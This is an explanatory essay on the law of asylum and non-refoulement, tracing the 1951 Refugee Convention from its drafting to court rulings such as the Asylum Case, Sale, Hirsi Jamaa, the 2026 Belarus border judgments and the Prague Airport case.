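# Asylum and non-refoulement: why refuge depends on there being more than one sovereign

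## What asylum is and how it became law

Asylum is protection, with permission to stay, that a state gives on its territory to someone fleeing another state. The related but narrower duty of non-refoulement (from the French *refouler*, to drive back) forbids a state from sending a person to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened. The main treaty on the subject is the 1951 Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees. Asylum and non-refoulement both require more than one sovereign. A sovereign is the highest authority over a territory, and no other authority can lawfully command it. A person threatened by one sovereign can therefore be safe under another, because the first has no authority over the second.

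Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre's flight shows how the parts of asylum work together. On 3 October 1948 a military rebellion broke out in Peru, and the government put it down the same day. The president blamed Haya de la Torre's party, the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, and outlawed it. Three weeks later a magistrate ordered the arrest of suspects still at large, including Haya de la Torre. Two days after that a military junta seized power, and it soon decreed summary courts-martial for rebels, with no appeal. Haya de la Torre stayed in hiding until 3 January 1949, when he asked for asylum at the Colombian embassy in Lima. The ambassador took him in and asked Peru for a safe-conduct, a guarantee that he could leave the country unharmed. Peru refused. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and the dates above come from its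 1950 judgment in the *Asylum Case*. Haya de la Torre lived in the embassy for five years, until Peru let him leave in 1954.

The story has the three parties of any asylum case: a persecutor, a fugitive and a state of refuge, meaning the state that a person flees to and that may protect them. Peru denied persecuting Haya de la Torre and said it was prosecuting a rebel. Many asylum claims involve a similar dispute. His flight was unusual because he had put himself under a foreign state's protection without leaving Peru, so the police who wanted him only had to wait outside.

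### Who counts as a refugee

The legal definition of a refugee is narrower than "a person who has fled". It appears in Article 1A(2) of the 1951 Convention, which the UN's refugee agency, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), publishes with its later amendment in *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*. The definition is a single long sentence, and nearly every clause excludes some people.

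A refugee must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution. Officials who decide claims usually split this into two requirements, that the applicant is really afraid and that the facts give grounds for the fear. A person can qualify before being harmed. The drafters did not define persecution or specify who must be doing it.

The persecution must also be for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion. The delegates who met in Geneva in July 1951 started with the four reasons listed in the United Nations' *Texts of the Draft Convention and the Draft Protocol* (1951) and added social group. Someone fleeing famine, or shelling that threatens everyone in a city equally, does not meet the definition on that ground alone.

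A refugee must also be "outside the country of his nationality", and the rest of the subject depends on this clause. Two people may fear the same police force for the same reason, but the one who has crossed the border can be a refugee while the one hiding ten miles short of it cannot. Haya de la Torre would not have met this requirement, because the embassy that sheltered him was in his own country. At the end of June 2026, according to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance*, conflict and violence had displaced 69.4 million people within their own countries, compared with 41.7 million refugees. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) describes the internally displaced as living "without the formal protections accorded to refugees". Human rights law still covers them, but the authority that has to apply it is the state they are hiding from, or one too weak to help. In the 1951 Convention, states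 made promises about what each would do on its own territory. Few governments would sign a treaty that committed them to protecting people on another state's territory.

Lastly, the person must be unable to use the protection of their own country, or unwilling to use it because of the fear. For someone with no nationality, the relevant country is the one where they used to live. A person with two nationalities must lack the protection of both countries.

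Even someone who meets the Convention's definition of a refugee is excluded if there are serious reasons to think that they have committed a war crime, a crime against humanity or a serious non-political crime before admission to the state of refuge. The Convention also does not apply to people whom another UN agency already looks after, which in practice means most Palestine refugees. Refugee status ends when people go back to relying on their own government, when they acquire a new nationality and its protection, or when the danger at home has gone.

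### Protection as a substitute

On these terms, refugee status lasts for as long as a person has no state of their own to turn to. Lawyers call this idea surrogate protection, under which foreign states step in only when a person's own state fails to protect them. The leading statement of it is the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Canada v. Ward* (1993).

Patrick Ward joined the Irish National Liberation Army, a republican paramilitary group, which assigned him to guard hostages. He let them go when he learned that the group planned to kill them. The group tortured him and sentenced him to death. He escaped, served a prison term in Ireland for his part in the hostage-taking, and then flew to Canada and claimed refugee status. The Irish state had not persecuted him, so the Canadian courts had to decide whether persecution must come from a state, one of the issues listed in the law report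 *Re Attorney-General of Canada v. Ward* (2021). Lower courts had given conflicting answers, as Tranter, a researcher at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, explained in a 1993 note on the case.

The Supreme Court's answer was no. The judgment, as quoted by Tranter, treats international protection as a surrogate, "coming into play only upon failure of national support". The home state's failure counts whether it results from weakness or hostility. But the judges presumed that a functioning state can protect its people, and a claimant has to rebut that presumption with clear and convincing evidence. Ward could do so for Ireland, whose police admitted that they could not keep him safe. He was also a British national, however, and nobody had properly examined whether Britain could protect him, so the Court sent the case back for a new hearing on that question.

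French and German courts resisted the broad reading. They long required that the persecution be traceable to a state, and changed course only around 2004, when a European Union directive recognized persecution by private groups. Their position had some logic if asylum is a judgment on a government that has turned on its own people, since a government that is merely losing to gunmen has not done that. But the fugitive faces the same danger either way, and Article 1A(2) does not require that the state be guilty.

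Haya de la Torre was fleeing a state, but Ward's case also shows that the persecutor need not be a sovereign. Ward wanted Canada to give him distance from the paramilitaries and a police force they could not evade. He still needed a second state, because the first could not protect him and surrogate protection requires another state to provide it. The Court was prepared to make him try a third state before Canada owed him anything.

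### Asylum abroad and asylum in an embassy

In the *Asylum Case*, Colombia asked the judges to declare that the state granting asylum decides, alone and finally, whether the fugitive's offence is political or an ordinary crime. It also asked them to declare that Peru had to let Haya de la Torre leave.

Colombia based its claim to decide alone partly on treaties about extradition, the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. The International Court of Justice replied that this confused territorial asylum with diplomatic asylum. In territorial asylum, the fugitive is already in the state of refuge, which is governing its own territory when it decides whether to hand them over. This does not infringe any right of the state they fled. Diplomatic asylum, which an embassy or a warship offers, happens on the territory of the state that wants the person. It takes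 a suspect away from the local courts, and so it "involves a derogation from the sovereignty of that State". A state therefore needs a specific legal basis each time it grants diplomatic asylum.

Colombia did not have one. The Havana Convention on Asylum of 1928, which bound both countries, contained no such power. A treaty signed at Montevideo in 1933 did, but Peru had never ratified it. Colombia also cited many Latin American politicians who had sheltered in embassies, but the judges found these cases too inconsistent, and too influenced by political convenience, to establish a binding custom. They rejected the claim by fourteen votes to two. They also rejected the demand for a safe-conduct, by fifteen to one, because they read the Havana treaty as requiring Peru to grant one only if Peru had first asked for the man to be sent away, and it had not.

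Peru counter-claimed that the asylum was unlawful from the start, and won half of its case. It failed to show that military rebellion was a common crime. But the Court held by ten votes to six that this was not one of the "urgent cases" to which the Havana treaty confined asylum, because three months had passed since the rebellion and an embassy could not shelter anyone from ordinary prosecution. The judges allowed an exception where a government bends its courts to political ends, but did not find that here. This finding is the weakest part of the judgment. Peru was under a junta and a state of siege, and the majority took its assurance that the new courts-martial would not try Haya de la Torre from a declaration by the government he was hiding from.

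The distinction between the two kinds of asylum has lasted better. States can change it by agreement, as Latin American governments did in 1954 when they signed a convention at Caracas that gave the sheltering state the power Colombia had claimed. Without such an agreement, an embassy can offer little more than a place to stay. The 1950 judgment found that Colombia should not have admitted the man in its embassy, but a second judgment in 1951 held that it did not have to hand him over. If he had crossed the border into Colombia instead, Peru could have requested his extradition, and Colombia would have decided, subject to its treaties.

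### From the Nansen passport to the 1967 Protocol

Territorial asylum is old, but for most of its history it was a favour. States began to write common rules only after the First World War, when more than a million people had fled Russia and the Soviet government stripped most of them of their citizenship. Without papers, they could not lawfully travel on to another country. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer who was the League of Nations' first commissioner for refugees, devised an identity certificate for them. Governments agreed to recognise this "Nansen passport" in place of an ordinary one, but they were not obliged to admit its holders.

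The rules that followed covered refugees one group at a time. Agreements of 1926 and 1928 applied to Russians, Armenians and a few smaller peoples. The Convention of 28 October 1933 turned these arrangements into a binding treaty, the first to include a duty not to send refugees back, but fewer than ten states ratified it. Another convention, in February 1938, dealt with refugees from Germany. A few months later, most of the governments that met at Évian declined to take more of them. Under this method, refugee status depended on where a person came from, and people fleeing a new persecution were not covered until states agreed on another treaty.

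The 1951 Convention replaced the lists with a general definition. Twenty-six states sent delegates to Geneva, and they adopted the text on 25 July by 24 votes to none. It came into force in April 1954. Article 33 contains the duty not to send refugees back, and other articles set out what a state owes to refugees on its territory, such as access to courts, elementary schooling for their children and a travel document. The travel document improves on Nansen's because the state that issues it must let the holder back in.

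The delegates were careful about what they promised. The draft preamble referred to burdens arising from "the exercise of the right of asylum", but the final text refers to "the grant of asylum", which makes asylum something a state gives rather than a right a fugitive exercises. They also limited the definition to people who had fled because of "events occurring before 1 January 1951", and let each state choose whether that meant events in Europe or events anywhere. With those limits, the treaty mostly dealt with the aftermath of the Second World War.

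New refugees kept appearing, so the 1967 Protocol removed the Convention's date limit. It also stopped states from limiting their obligations to people displaced by events in Europe, except for states that had already done so. Türkiye still keeps that limit, while hosting one of the largest refugee populations in the world. A state can join the Protocol without joining the Convention, as the United States did in 1968. UNHCR counted 147 states that had joined one or both by December 2010, and Nauru and South Sudan have joined since.

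### Where refugees are now

UNHCR counted 41.7 million refugees at the end of June 2026, a wider group than Article 1A(2) describes. The total includes 6 million Palestine refugees, who fall under a separate UN agency, and 7.2 million "other people in need of international protection", many of whom no official has ever assessed against the definition. Another 8.6 million people had applied for asylum and were waiting for a decision.

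About 65 per cent of refugees live in a country next to their own, and 71 per cent live in low- and middle-income countries. According to the count UNHCR released in June 2026, Colombia hosted the most refugees at the end of 2025 (2.8 million), followed by Germany (2.7 million), Türkiye (2.4 million) and Uganda (1.9 million). Iran, Chad and Pakistan each hosted between 1.3 and 1.7 million. The largest groups in UNHCR's *Refugee Population Statistics Database* came from Venezuela (6.5 million), Ukraine (5.2 million) and Syria (4.9 million).

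A host country can also stop offering refuge. Around 2.9 million Afghans returned home in 2025, and UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) describes most of those returns as involuntary and the result of new policies in their host countries.

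## The duty not to send refugees back

Most of the Afghans who went home in 2025 came from Iran or Pakistan. Whether either government could lawfully make a particular person leave depends first on the duty of non-refoulement in Article 33 of the 1951 Convention, which Iran has joined but Pakistan has not.

Article 33(1) forbids states from expelling a refugee, or returning one by any method, to a place where the refugee's life or freedom would be in danger for one of the five reasons in the refugee definition. It is a single sentence, but the delegates who wrote it argued over most of its phrases. Weis, who helped prepare the treaty and later ran UNHCR's legal division, published the records of those arguments with a commentary in *The Refugee Convention, 1951*.

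### The words of Article 33(1)

The phrase "No Contracting State" limits the treaty duty to governments that have joined the Convention or its 1967 Protocol. UNHCR argues that customary international law now binds other governments too, but the duty is hard to enforce against a government that disagrees.

The words "expel or return ('refouler')" gave the delegates the most trouble. The Swiss delegate took "expel" to mean removing someone the state had already admitted, and "return" to mean removing someone who had entered but did not yet live there. On that reading, a state could turn people away at its border because they had not entered. The British delegate remarked that "return" was only the nearest English word to *refoulement*, so the president of the conference had the French verb printed beside it in brackets. This did little to settle whether the duty applied at the border, since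 *refoulement* in French and Belgian law, as Weis points out, includes turning someone away at the frontier. Later agreements tend to use the wider meaning. The Organisation of African Unity's refugee convention of 1969, for example, expressly forbids rejection at the frontier.

The term "refugee" covers anyone who meets the definition, whether or not an official has confirmed it. Otherwise a state could escape the duty by never examining the claim.

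The words "in any manner whatsoever" in Article 33 seem to include extradition. France asked the conference to record that the article did not affect extradition, and Britain argued that extradition treaties were a separate matter. Weis found the British arguments "hardly convincing", and some courts have agreed with him. In 1958 Austria's Supreme Court relied on Article 33 when it refused to extradite a man to Yugoslavia for property crimes, and it pointed out that Austria could try him instead.

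The 1933 treaty dealt only with a refugee's country of origin. Article 33 widened the rule by using the word "territories", which covers any place where the refugee would be in danger for one of the five reasons.

The phrase "would be threatened" in Article 33 sets the level of risk. Weis thought it meant the same as "well-founded fear" in the refugee definition, but American judges disagree. In *INS v. Stevic* (1984) and *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a one-in-ten chance of persecution may be enough for asylum, which the government can still refuse. Withholding of removal, the American version of Article 33, is mandatory but protects only people who are more likely than not to face persecution.

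### Why there is no duty to grant asylum

A UN committee of government representatives drafted the article in 1950. The committee noted in its commentary that a refugee need not "in all cases be admitted to the country where he seeks entry". The representative of the International Refugee Organization, the UN agency that then looked after refugees, described the article as imposing a "negative duty". States could not send a refugee to certain places, but they did not have to let anyone settle.

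Several governments wanted the limit to be even clearer. At Geneva in July 1951, the Dutch delegate asked the conference to record that Article 33 did not cover mass migration across a frontier, or attempts at it. His request rested on a Swiss reading that Belgium, West Germany, Italy and Sweden had already backed. Nobody objected, and the president put the interpretation on the record. The delegates then adopted the article by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions.

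Governments worried that they could not control how many refugees arrived. The Dutch delegate explained that the Netherlands bordered other countries and could not promise to take unlimited arrivals unless governments organised a way to share them. A duty to admit refugees would in effect have let a persecuting government decide how many people its neighbours had to accept. A duty not to return them leaves the state of refuge some choice, since it can let a refugee stay without granting asylum, or find another country willing to take them. The French delegate added that governments would hesitate to grant asylum if they could never withdraw it.

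The compromise works only if another country will take the refugee. Otherwise, a duty not to return them becomes a duty to let them stay, which the delegates had said they were not accepting. Britain warned in 1950 that it could not put off a deportation indefinitely for someone with no realistic prospect of admission elsewhere.

The president's ruling on mass migration may carry little weight today. The treaty's text has no exemption for mass migration, and drafting records are only secondary evidence of what a treaty means. In 1981 UNHCR's Executive Committee, which is made up of governments, concluded that states must observe non-refoulement even when refugees arrive in very large numbers. But governments that want a narrow duty can still cite the ruling.

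### Exceptions, exclusions and penalties

In 1950 the French delegate called any possibility of sending a genuine refugee home "absolutely inhuman". A year later France and Britain proposed the exception that became Article 33(2). Cold War tensions had risen in the meantime, and the British delegate expected that some refugees would be tempted to work for a foreign power against the country sheltering them.

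The exception applies if there are reasonable grounds for regarding a refugee as a danger to the country's security, or if the refugee has a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and is a danger to the community. A conviction alone is not enough. Weis thought that someone who had committed a grave crime in a moment of passion might pose no further threat, and that the state had to weigh the risk to itself against what awaited the refugee if returned.

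Denmark's delegate wanted an assurance that the state of refuge could not treat a refugee as a danger to its security if a great power demanded the refugee back and refusing would cause a political crisis. Britain replied that the article did not cover such a case. Without that limit, a persecutor strong enough to frighten its neighbours could trigger the exception just by making threats.

Unlike Article 33(2), Article 1F takes a person out of the Convention altogether. It excludes people suspected of war crimes, crimes against peace, serious non-political crimes, or acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. Because it concerns what the person has done, it requires neither a conviction nor any future danger. A serious crime committed in another country before admission falls under Article 1F, while one committed after admission falls under Article 33(2). The word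 "non-political" is there to protect people like Haya de la Torre, who was accused of rebellion, which is a crime in every country.

People fleeing their own government can rarely get a visa first, so Article 31 forbids states to penalise refugees for entering or staying illegally. The protection applies only if they came directly from the place of danger, report to the authorities without delay and show good cause. The meaning of "directly" is contested. In *ex parte Adimi* (1999), the High Court in London held that refugees have some choice about where to claim asylum and do not lose this protection by making a short stopover in a safe country. Article 31 does not stop a state from moving refugees on to another safe country.

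### Stricter bans on return to torture

Someone who falls outside Article 33 may still have protection under human rights law. The Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, expressly forbids states to expel, return or extradite anyone to a country where they would be in danger of torture. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment but does not mention removal. The European Court of Human Rights interpreted it as also barring removal to face such treatment in *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), when it held that Britain could not extradite a murder suspect to face years on death row in Virginia.

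| | Refugee Convention, Article 33 | Convention against Torture, Article 3 | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Refugees | Anyone | Anyone |
| Danger covered | Threats to life or freedom for one of five reasons | Torture involving a public official, at least by acquiescence | Torture, or inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, from any source |
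| Exceptions | Danger to national security or the community | None | None |

*Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996) shows why the last row matters. Britain wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India as a threat to national security, and argued that the judges should weigh that threat against the risk of ill-treatment. The Court refused by twelve votes to seven, holding that the danger he posed in Britain made no difference if the risk in India was real. Under Article 33(2), that danger could have decided the case.

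### Where the duty begins

After a coup in Haiti in September 1991, thousands of people set out for Florida in small boats. The US Coast Guard stopped them at sea, and at first officials interviewed them to find out who might be a refugee. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Coast Guard to take them back to Haiti without interviews. President Bill Clinton kept the order.

In *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the Coast Guard's return of Haitians intercepted at sea, ruling by eight votes to one that Article 33 does not apply on the high seas. The majority read "return", which the article pairs with the French *refouler*, as meaning to turn people away at a border. They also pointed to the exception in Article 33(2) for refugees who are a danger to the country in which they are present. Since a refugee at sea is in no country, the exception could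 not apply there, and applying Article 33(1) would give a dangerous refugee on a boat more protection than one in Miami. The majority also cited the Dutch statement of 1951. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented. He thought the case was simple because the treaty forbade returning refugees and the Coast Guard was returning them.

The argument from Article 33(2) is the majority's best, but it may show only that the drafters were thinking of people already on land when they wrote the exception. The Dutch statement is weaker support because the Netherlands was worried about large groups arriving at its border, and none of the delegates discussed a government sending ships out to collect refugees and return them to the country they had fled. The majority accepted that the drafters might not have imagined this practice and that it might violate the spirit of Article 33.

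The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012). In May 2009 Italian ships intercepted about 200 people who had left Libya by boat. The crews took them on board and handed them over in Tripoli, without identifying them or asking whether they wanted asylum. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans brought a case to the Court. Italy argued that it had only carried out a rescue in international waters. The Grand Chamber, the Court's panel of seventeen judges for its most important cases, ruled unanimously against Italy. The European Convention protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", and people on an Italian military ship with an Italian crew were under Italy's control wherever the ship was. *Sale* and *Hirsi Jamaa* interpret different treaties, so the two rulings are compatible.

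Control is harder to establish when guards only block the way. In *A.R. and Others v. Poland*, decided in November 2026, the Court treated Polish guards who stopped people from crossing at unauthorised points as passive and non-coercive. *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas 2026) explains that this limited Poland's responsibility for people on the far side of the border. Four judges dissented. In *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado*, the US Supreme Court has faced a similar question about people stopped just short of the Mexican border.

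### The Belarus border judgments of 2026

*A.R.* was one of three cases about the same crisis. In spring 2021 Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, angry at EU sanctions, indicated that Belarus would no longer stop migrants from travelling through it to the EU, according to Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over pushbacks* (2026). Belarus then encouraged, helped and sometimes forced tens of thousands of people to cross into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026). The three states sent many of these people straight back, a practice known as a pushback.

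The applicants were originally 32 Afghans in the Polish case, 26 Iraqi Kurds in the Latvian one and four Cubans in the Lithuanian one. *Legitimising migrant 'instrumentalisation'* (Border Criminologies, 2026), written by lawyers from a Berlin human rights organisation, summarises the applicants' accounts of beatings with rifle butts, electric shocks, sexual violence, and being left in freezing forests without enough food. The governments replied that they were under attack by a state using migrants as an instrument. Seven other governments supported them, including Denmark's, which called a migrant in this position both a person with rights and "a hybrid weapon".

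The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against pushbacks to Belarus before. According to the campaign group Liberties, the court found in *M.K. and Others v. Poland* (2020) that border guards at the Terespol crossing had systematically ignored asylum requests. The court had also held that before a state sends an asylum seeker to an intermediate country without examining the claim, it must check that the person can get a proper asylum procedure there.

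On 24 November 2026 the Grand Chamber made an exception for what it called the "instrumentalisation of migration", when a state moves people across a border in order to destabilise its neighbours. The reasoning appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), its press release on the three judgments. States may restrict entry or even close their borders completely. Sending someone back to the instrumentalising state does not in itself breach Article 3, and the authorities need not check whether that state has an adequate asylum procedure. Before removing people, however, they must detect two categories:

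- people with evident personal vulnerabilities, such as age, ill health or disability
- people with a specific basis for claiming that removal would evidently expose them to an immediate threat to life, or to ill-treatment serious enough to breach Article 3

People in the second category have to produce what evidence they reasonably can. The Court promised to consider any good reason why evidence is missing.

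Poland lost over one man, the first applicant, whom it sent back to Belarus on 20 October 2021 despite an interim measure from the Court, an emergency order to leave things as they are while a case is pending. That placed him in the second category. Latvia lost over the children and the family members with them, but won over the adults who had come without children. Those findings were unanimous. Lithuania won on the removals by eleven votes to six because the Cubans fitted neither category, but it lost over holding them for six months in closed centres with no way to challenge their detention. Pozirk reported damages of €25,000 against Poland, €97,500 against Latvia and €60,000 against Lithuania.

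The Court saw a threat to the human rights system itself. In passages quoted in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri, 2026), the judges accused Belarus of trying to "exploit the Convention" by using member states' obligations to weaken their borders. They insisted that Article 3 remains absolute. A Polish deputy minister called the outcome a victory.

Mandi Mudarikwa, Amnesty International's head of strategic litigation, objected in *Europe* (2026), a statement issued the same day, that the judgments reserve an absolute protection for people who can show that they are vulnerable or in immediate danger. She called the judgments a "devastating blow" but stressed that they were no "green light" for ignoring rights at the border. Schmalz (2026) argues in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* that, in practice, a person must now be either visibly vulnerable or very well trained in law and accompanied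 by lawyers to get protection at Europe's external border. The Polish case supports this, since the man who won was the one with a court order in force on the day the guards removed him.

A state may fairly ask what it should do when a hostile neighbour marches people to its border, and a rule that rewarded the neighbour would be a bad one. But the judges removed the question about asylum procedures in the situation where the answer is most likely to be no, because a government that uses migrants as a weapon is unlikely to protect them. The Lithuanian case also shows how little a guard can know without asking. Lithuania pushed the four Cubans back in March and April 2022, and in 2023, as Heri notes, it gave them refugee status. The two outcomes do not formally conflict, because the danger that made them refugees was in Cuba rather than Belarus, but Lithuania had repeatedly expelled people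 it later recognised as refugees.

### Sending refugees somewhere else

A state can also breach the duty indirectly, by sending a refugee to a country that then hands them to the persecutor. Lawyers call this chain refoulement. In 1951 Sweden proposed wording that explicitly forbade it. France objected that this would require a subjective judgment, and that a state whose neighbours all refused refugees could never expel one. The president of the conference added that a government expelling a refugee could not foresee how the receiving state would act. Sweden withdrew the wording but insisted that the article still cover at least some of these cases. Weis agreed in his commentary, and European judges now treat the principle as settled, though they have just made an exception for Belarus.

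Article 33 does not give refugees a choice of country, however, and many governments send them to a "safe third country", one considered safe that is neither the refugee's own nor the one asked for asylum. The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, allows a member state to reject a claim without deciding whether the person is a refugee if a third country would be safe for them. The person must not face persecution or serious harm there, the country must respect non-refoulement, and the person must be able to request and receive effective protection.

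The regulation originally required some connection between the person and the third country, such as family or an earlier stay. An amendment adopted in early 2026 removed that requirement. Having passed through the country is now enough, and so is an agreement with the EU or a member state under which the country takes asylum seekers and examines their claims. A refugee can therefore end up in a country they have never been to, though unaccompanied children are exempt from transfers that rest only on an agreement.

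A refugee's protection then depends on whether the third country is safe. Britain planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which promised in writing to treat them properly. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court accepted that the promise was made in good faith but doubted that Rwanda could keep it. Rwandan officials had recently rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis, and the judges found a real risk that genuine refugees would end up back in the countries they had fled. Parliament responded with a 2024 law declaring Rwanda safe. A new government dropped the plan that summer, before anyone had been forced to go.

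The United States uses third-country removals mainly for people whose cases are over. When a judge grants withholding of removal, the government cannot deport the person to a particular country but may still look for another. For decades it rarely found one and usually released the person into the US, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Trump administration has tried hard to find governments that will take these people and was pursuing a new deal with Liberia in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Lawyers see imminent decision in third-country deportation case* (2026).

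Moussa Diawara, a Malian, had lived in the US for about 25 years, and a US judge had barred his removal to Mali. American officials deported him to Ghana instead. *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations* (Rahman, 2026) reports his claim that Ghanaian officials put him on a plane to Mali within five days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that Ghana had given "diplomatic assurances for his safety", and questioned whether his fear was credible. If his account is right, the assurances did not protect him, and the US in effect removed him to Mali through Ghana despite the judge's order.

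The legal dispute is mainly about such assurances. Under guidance that DHS issued in March 2025, officials first ask whether the receiving country has promised not to persecute or torture the people it takes. If the State Department finds the promise credible, officials can remove people without asking about their fears. Human rights groups called the promises "boilerplate" in *Brief for Amici Curiae Human Rights Orgs* (2026). A federal court in Massachusetts ruled the policy unlawful in February 2026. According to JURIST's *US appeals court allows third-country removal of migrants while case on appeal* (2026), the court reasoned that the government cannot reliably know where people would face persecution without asking them. The government answered that people can object before removal, and that the court had no power to hear the case.

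By the end of September, two federal courts had ruled against the policy (Brockell, 2026, *Supreme Court Allows ICE to Restart Third-Country Removals*). The Supreme Court has let removals continue while it considers the case, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, but it has not ruled that the policy is lawful. It scheduled argument for 9 December 2026. According to *Third-Country Removal Reaches the Supreme Court* (Cruce, 2026), the justices may first have to decide whether judges can hear these claims.

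### Who enforces the duty

No international court hears refugees' complaints under the 1951 Convention. Article 35 obliges governments to cooperate with UNHCR, which can protest and intervene in court cases but cannot give orders. Article 38 lets one state sue another at the International Court of Justice over the treaty, but no state has ever done so. The refugee's own government is usually the persecutor, and other governments have little reason to start a dispute over someone else's citizen. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the domestic courts of the state that wants to remove the refugee, which can stop a removal if the person reaches a judge in time.

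The human rights treaties add some outside supervision. A UN committee hears individual complaints under the Convention against Torture if the state has agreed to this, but it cannot force the state to comply. The Strasbourg court's judgments are binding, and it can order a state to hold off while it considers a case. Poland ignored such an order in 2021, and five years later the court ruled against it and ordered it to pay damages.

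The EU has stronger tools. In 2024 its Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day it failed to comply with an earlier ruling on its treatment of asylum seekers. When Hungary did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. In a case brought by a Syrian family, the same court also ruled that Frontex, the EU's border agency, can be responsible for its part in a pushback. A lower court had held that only member states could be liable.

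Compensation usually comes too late to help the person who needed protection. Weis records the case of Amekrane, a Moroccan air force officer who took part in an attempt on the king's life and fled to Gibraltar, a British colony at the time. The authorities there sent him back, and Morocco executed him. His widow complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Strasbourg court, and Britain paid her without admitting that it owed her anything.

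## A right to leave without a right to enter

Non-refoulement mainly helps people who have already reached another state. Human rights law only partly addresses how people get there. It gives everyone a right to leave any country but a right to enter only their own.

### The texts on leaving and on asylum

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 as a non-binding statement of principles. In 1966 it adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Both include a right to leave any country, but only the Declaration mentions asylum.

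| | Leaving | Entering | Asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 13(2) | Everyone may leave any country, including their own | Everyone may return to their own country | Nothing |
| Universal Declaration, Article 14 | Nothing | Nothing | Everyone may "seek and enjoy" it in other countries, except to escape a genuine prosecution for a non-political crime or for acts against the UN's purposes |
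| Covenant, Article 12 | Everyone may leave any country, within limits needed for national security, public order, health or morals, or other people's rights | No state may arbitrarily keep people out of their own country | Nothing |

These texts pair the right to leave with a right to enter one's own country. Marques Pedro and Mindus (2021), in *A Right to Leave but No Right to Enter Elsewhere?*, draw on a 1963 UN report to explain that without a right to return, people who left and were refused entry everywhere else would have nowhere to go. Returning home may suit a student or a disappointed emigrant, but a refugee would be going back to the one country where they are in danger.

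Article 14 could have filled the gap. An early draft gave everyone a right to seek "and be granted" asylum. Britain proposed "and to enjoy" instead, and its delegate explained that the right of asylum was a state's right to offer refuge and to resist demands for extradition. The drafters accepted the change, so a person may ask for asylum and may benefit from it if a state agrees. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the time, called the formula "artificial to the point of flippancy", a remark that Lord Bingham recalled in the House of Lords' *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport and another* (2004). The criticism was fair, since few governments had ever forbidden a foreigner to ask for asylum. Legally, the article mainly helps the state that grants refuge, which can cite it when the fugitive's government complains.

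In 1967, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Territorial Asylum. Under its third article, states should not turn back anyone at the frontier who was entitled to rely on Article 14. But the declaration was not binding either, and it allowed exceptions for national security and mass arrivals. In January 1977, delegates from 92 states met in Geneva to turn it into a treaty. The draft would only have obliged states to try, in a humanitarian spirit, to grant asylum. After four weeks the delegates had agreed on a handful of articles, and the UN never reconvened the conference.

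The failure may have left asylum seekers worse off than if nobody had tried, because judges now cite it as evidence that governments considered and rejected a wider duty. An Australian judge did so in 2000, and Lord Bingham did so in 2004.

### Prague Airport, 2001

The case before Lord Bingham arose because the British government had arranged to turn people away before they left home. The number of Czech citizens claiming asylum in Britain had risen from 515 in 1998 to 1,200 in 2000, and nearly all of them were Roma. Skinheads sometimes attacked Roma in the Czech Republic, and some Roma may have faced discrimination in jobs, schooling and services, but British officials rarely accepted that this amounted to persecution. They decided 1,800 Czech cases in 2000, granting asylum in ten and exceptional permission to stay in another ten.

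Czech visitors did not need a visa to enter the UK, so in February 2001 the British and Czech governments agreed that British immigration officers could work at Prague Airport and decide there who could enter. The officers refused anyone who admitted to planning an asylum claim or whom they suspected of planning one, and airlines would not carry the people they refused. Czechs made more than 200 asylum claims on arriving in Britain in the three weeks before the operation began on 18 July, and 20 in the three weeks after.

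Six Roma whom the officers had refused took the government to court, together with the European Roma Rights Centre in Budapest. They lost on refugee law at every level. In the main opinion on this point in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Bingham held that the six were not refugees under the 1951 Convention because they had never left their own country. He also held that Britain had not returned them to the Czech Republic, because they were still there.

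Their barrister, Lord Lester, had a good argument from *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), in which the authorities had stopped a prisoner from consulting a solicitor about a libel claim. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial must include access to a court, because the right is useless to someone who cannot get to one. Lester argued that a right to have an asylum claim considered must likewise bar a state from blocking the journey. Bingham answered that Golder undoubtedly had a right to a fair trial and the judges only had to decide how far it went, whereas the Refugee Convention gave the six Roma no rights at all while they were still at home. He said a court could interpret what governments had agreed but could not add what they "might, or in an ideal world would, have agreed".

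Lester also argued that customary law had become broader than the treaty since 1951. Bingham tested this against what governments did. Since 1987 Britain had fined airlines and shipping companies £2,000 for each passenger they brought in without the right documents. By October 1996 it had fined more than 440 of them a total of £97.6 million. Fifteen of seventeen western European countries had similar rules by 1999. Bingham reasoned that if states could use visas and fines to keep asylum seekers off planes, they could also post an officer at the departure gate.

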